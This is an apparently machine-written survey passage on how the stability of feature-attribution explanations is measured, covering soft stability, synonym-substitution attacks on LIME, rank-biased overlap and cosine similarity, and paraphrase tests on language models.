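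Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, use "stability" for a different property. Their test hides everything except the top-ranked features and then reveals a few more. In one example, LIME's selected patches of a photograph were enough for a Vision Transformer to recognise a loggerhead sea turtle. Revealing three more patches changed the prediction to "coral reef".

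Soft stability is the probability that the prediction stays the same when the tester adds a random set of up to r features to the explanation. The earlier notion of hard stability requires every such set to preserve the prediction, which is rarely feasible to check. Soft stability can be estimated by sampling. To be within ε of the true value with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the tester needs

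N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

samples. For an error of at most 0.1 with 90% confidence, 150 samples are enough, however many features the input has.

Jin and colleagues tested the top 25% of features on 2,000 ImageNet pictures and about 10,700 tweets. On the pictures, LIME and SHAP had higher soft stability than Integrated Gradients and another gradient-based method, and all four beat random selection. On the tweets, the methods were hard to tell apart. Averaging the model's predictions over inputs with randomly hidden features usually raised soft stability, with little loss of accuracy if the model kept at least half of the features.

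This property resembles sufficiency more than semantic stability, because it concerns the prediction and doesn't involve comparing two attribution maps. In the earlier example of a review classifier, "superb" alone or "excellent" alone gives a probability of 0.6, and adding words can't lower it. Both explanations have a soft stability of 1, so a method could switch from one word to the other after a harmless edit without changing the score.

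### Edits to text with a known meaning

Edits whose effect on meaning is known in advance can test whether a measure recognises preserved meaning. Burger and colleagues come closest to running this test. They replaced words with near neighbours, required the predicted class to stay the same, and searched for edits that made LIME's explanations look as different as possible, repeating the search with several measures.

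One of these, rank-biased overlap, compares the top word, then the top two, then the top three and so on, and gives each step less weight than the one before:

RBO = (1 − p) × Σ pᵈ⁻¹ × (share of common words in the top d).

A smaller p puts more weight on the first few words. In the example with "vomit", the shares for the top one, two, three and four words are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 3/4, and the RBO for p = 0.5 is 0.75.

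The next table shows how often the search lowered the similarity to 50% or less for descriptions of symptoms. Burger and colleagues then rescored the same edits, counting synonyms as full or partial matches.

| Measure | Words compared by spelling | Synonyms count as matches |
|---|---|---|
| "Kendall" distance | 100% | 96% |
| Jaccard index | 98% | 8% |
| Spearman's footrule (total change in position) | 92% | 0% |
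| RBO, p = 0.5 | 24% | 24% |
| RBO, p = 0.7 | 20% | 12% |
| RBO, p = 0.9 | 8% | 0% |

When the Jaccard index and Spearman's footrule indicated that an explanation had changed, it was usually because they treated a synonym as a new feature. Matching synonyms to the original words changed their results far more than RBO's. The poor result for "Kendall" does not apply to the usual Kendall correlation, because the printed formula counts the positions where the two lists have different words. Inserting one word at the top would shift all the others and make every position differ.

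A measure that raises few alarms isn't necessarily good, since one that always returned 1 would raise none. To detect that fault, the test would also need edits that change the meaning. Some of the edits did so unintentionally. For example, one attack turned "having headaches" into "assuming headaches". Burger and colleagues note that text quality declines as the search requires lower similarity.

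They did not test cosine similarity either. In the "vomit" example, the cosine between the two six-word lists is 0.95 if words are matched by spelling and 0.98 if "vomit" and "puked" also count as a match, with words missing from a list scored as zero. Both values are high mainly because "heartburn" dominates both explanations, with scores of 1.77 and 2.16. The other three words in the original top four could have disappeared without lowering the cosine below 0.9.

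In tests on language models, paraphrasing also changed the explanations, by an amount that depended on the metric. In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), explanations of paraphrased prompts had an average top-5 overlap of 0.86 with the originals but a rank correlation of 0.69. The leading features mostly stayed in the top five, while the order of the rest changed more. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) scored the stability of SHAP explanations for BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT on two sets of film reviews. The score was lower for the paraphrased texts in all twelve comparisons, by 9% to 23%.

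*Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) has an advantage over these tests because it checks explanations against labelled evidence. Comparing two maps alone cannot show which one is right. The paper identifies which turns of a conversation, and which passages within them, led a language model to give an unsafe answer. Paraphrasing each user turn left the labels unchanged but lowered the F1 score for finding the right turns from 61.9 to 46.9. The score for passages fell less, from 91.4 to 88.0.

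### Do directional measures do best?

No study has shown that directional measures, such as cosine similarity, are the best way to tell whether an explanation has kept its meaning. The Stability Suite and Burger and colleagues left out cosine similarity, and Kiourti and colleagues measured Euclidean distance. Tolay included cosine similarity but used only edits meant to preserve meaning, which shows where the measures give different results but not which results are correct.

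Cosine similarity is better justified for some changes than for others. It correctly stays the same when all the scores rise proportionally, and it changes when important features change their signs or shares, as the decision tree's explanations of attacks suggest. For shifts, rotations and synonyms, matching the features first matters more than the choice of measure.

The largest scores dominate cosine similarity, so it can be the same for an edit that preserves the features' roles and one that doesn't. Suppose the original map is (10, 1, 1, 0, 0). One edit gives (4, 1, 1, 0, 0), which keeps the same three features in the same roles. Another gives (10, 0, 0, 1, 1), which replaces two of the three. Both have a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the original. Top-3 overlap, a simpler measure, distinguishes them, with a value of 1 for the first edit and 0.33 for the second.

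A decisive experiment would need two sets of edits that leave the predicted class unchanged, one that preserves the evidence a model uses and one that changes it. Ju and colleagues' two-part model could supply them, because the words that reach its classifier are known. For each measure, the tester would count how often an edit that preserves the evidence gets a higher similarity score than one that changes it. A perfect measure would rank every pair correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.
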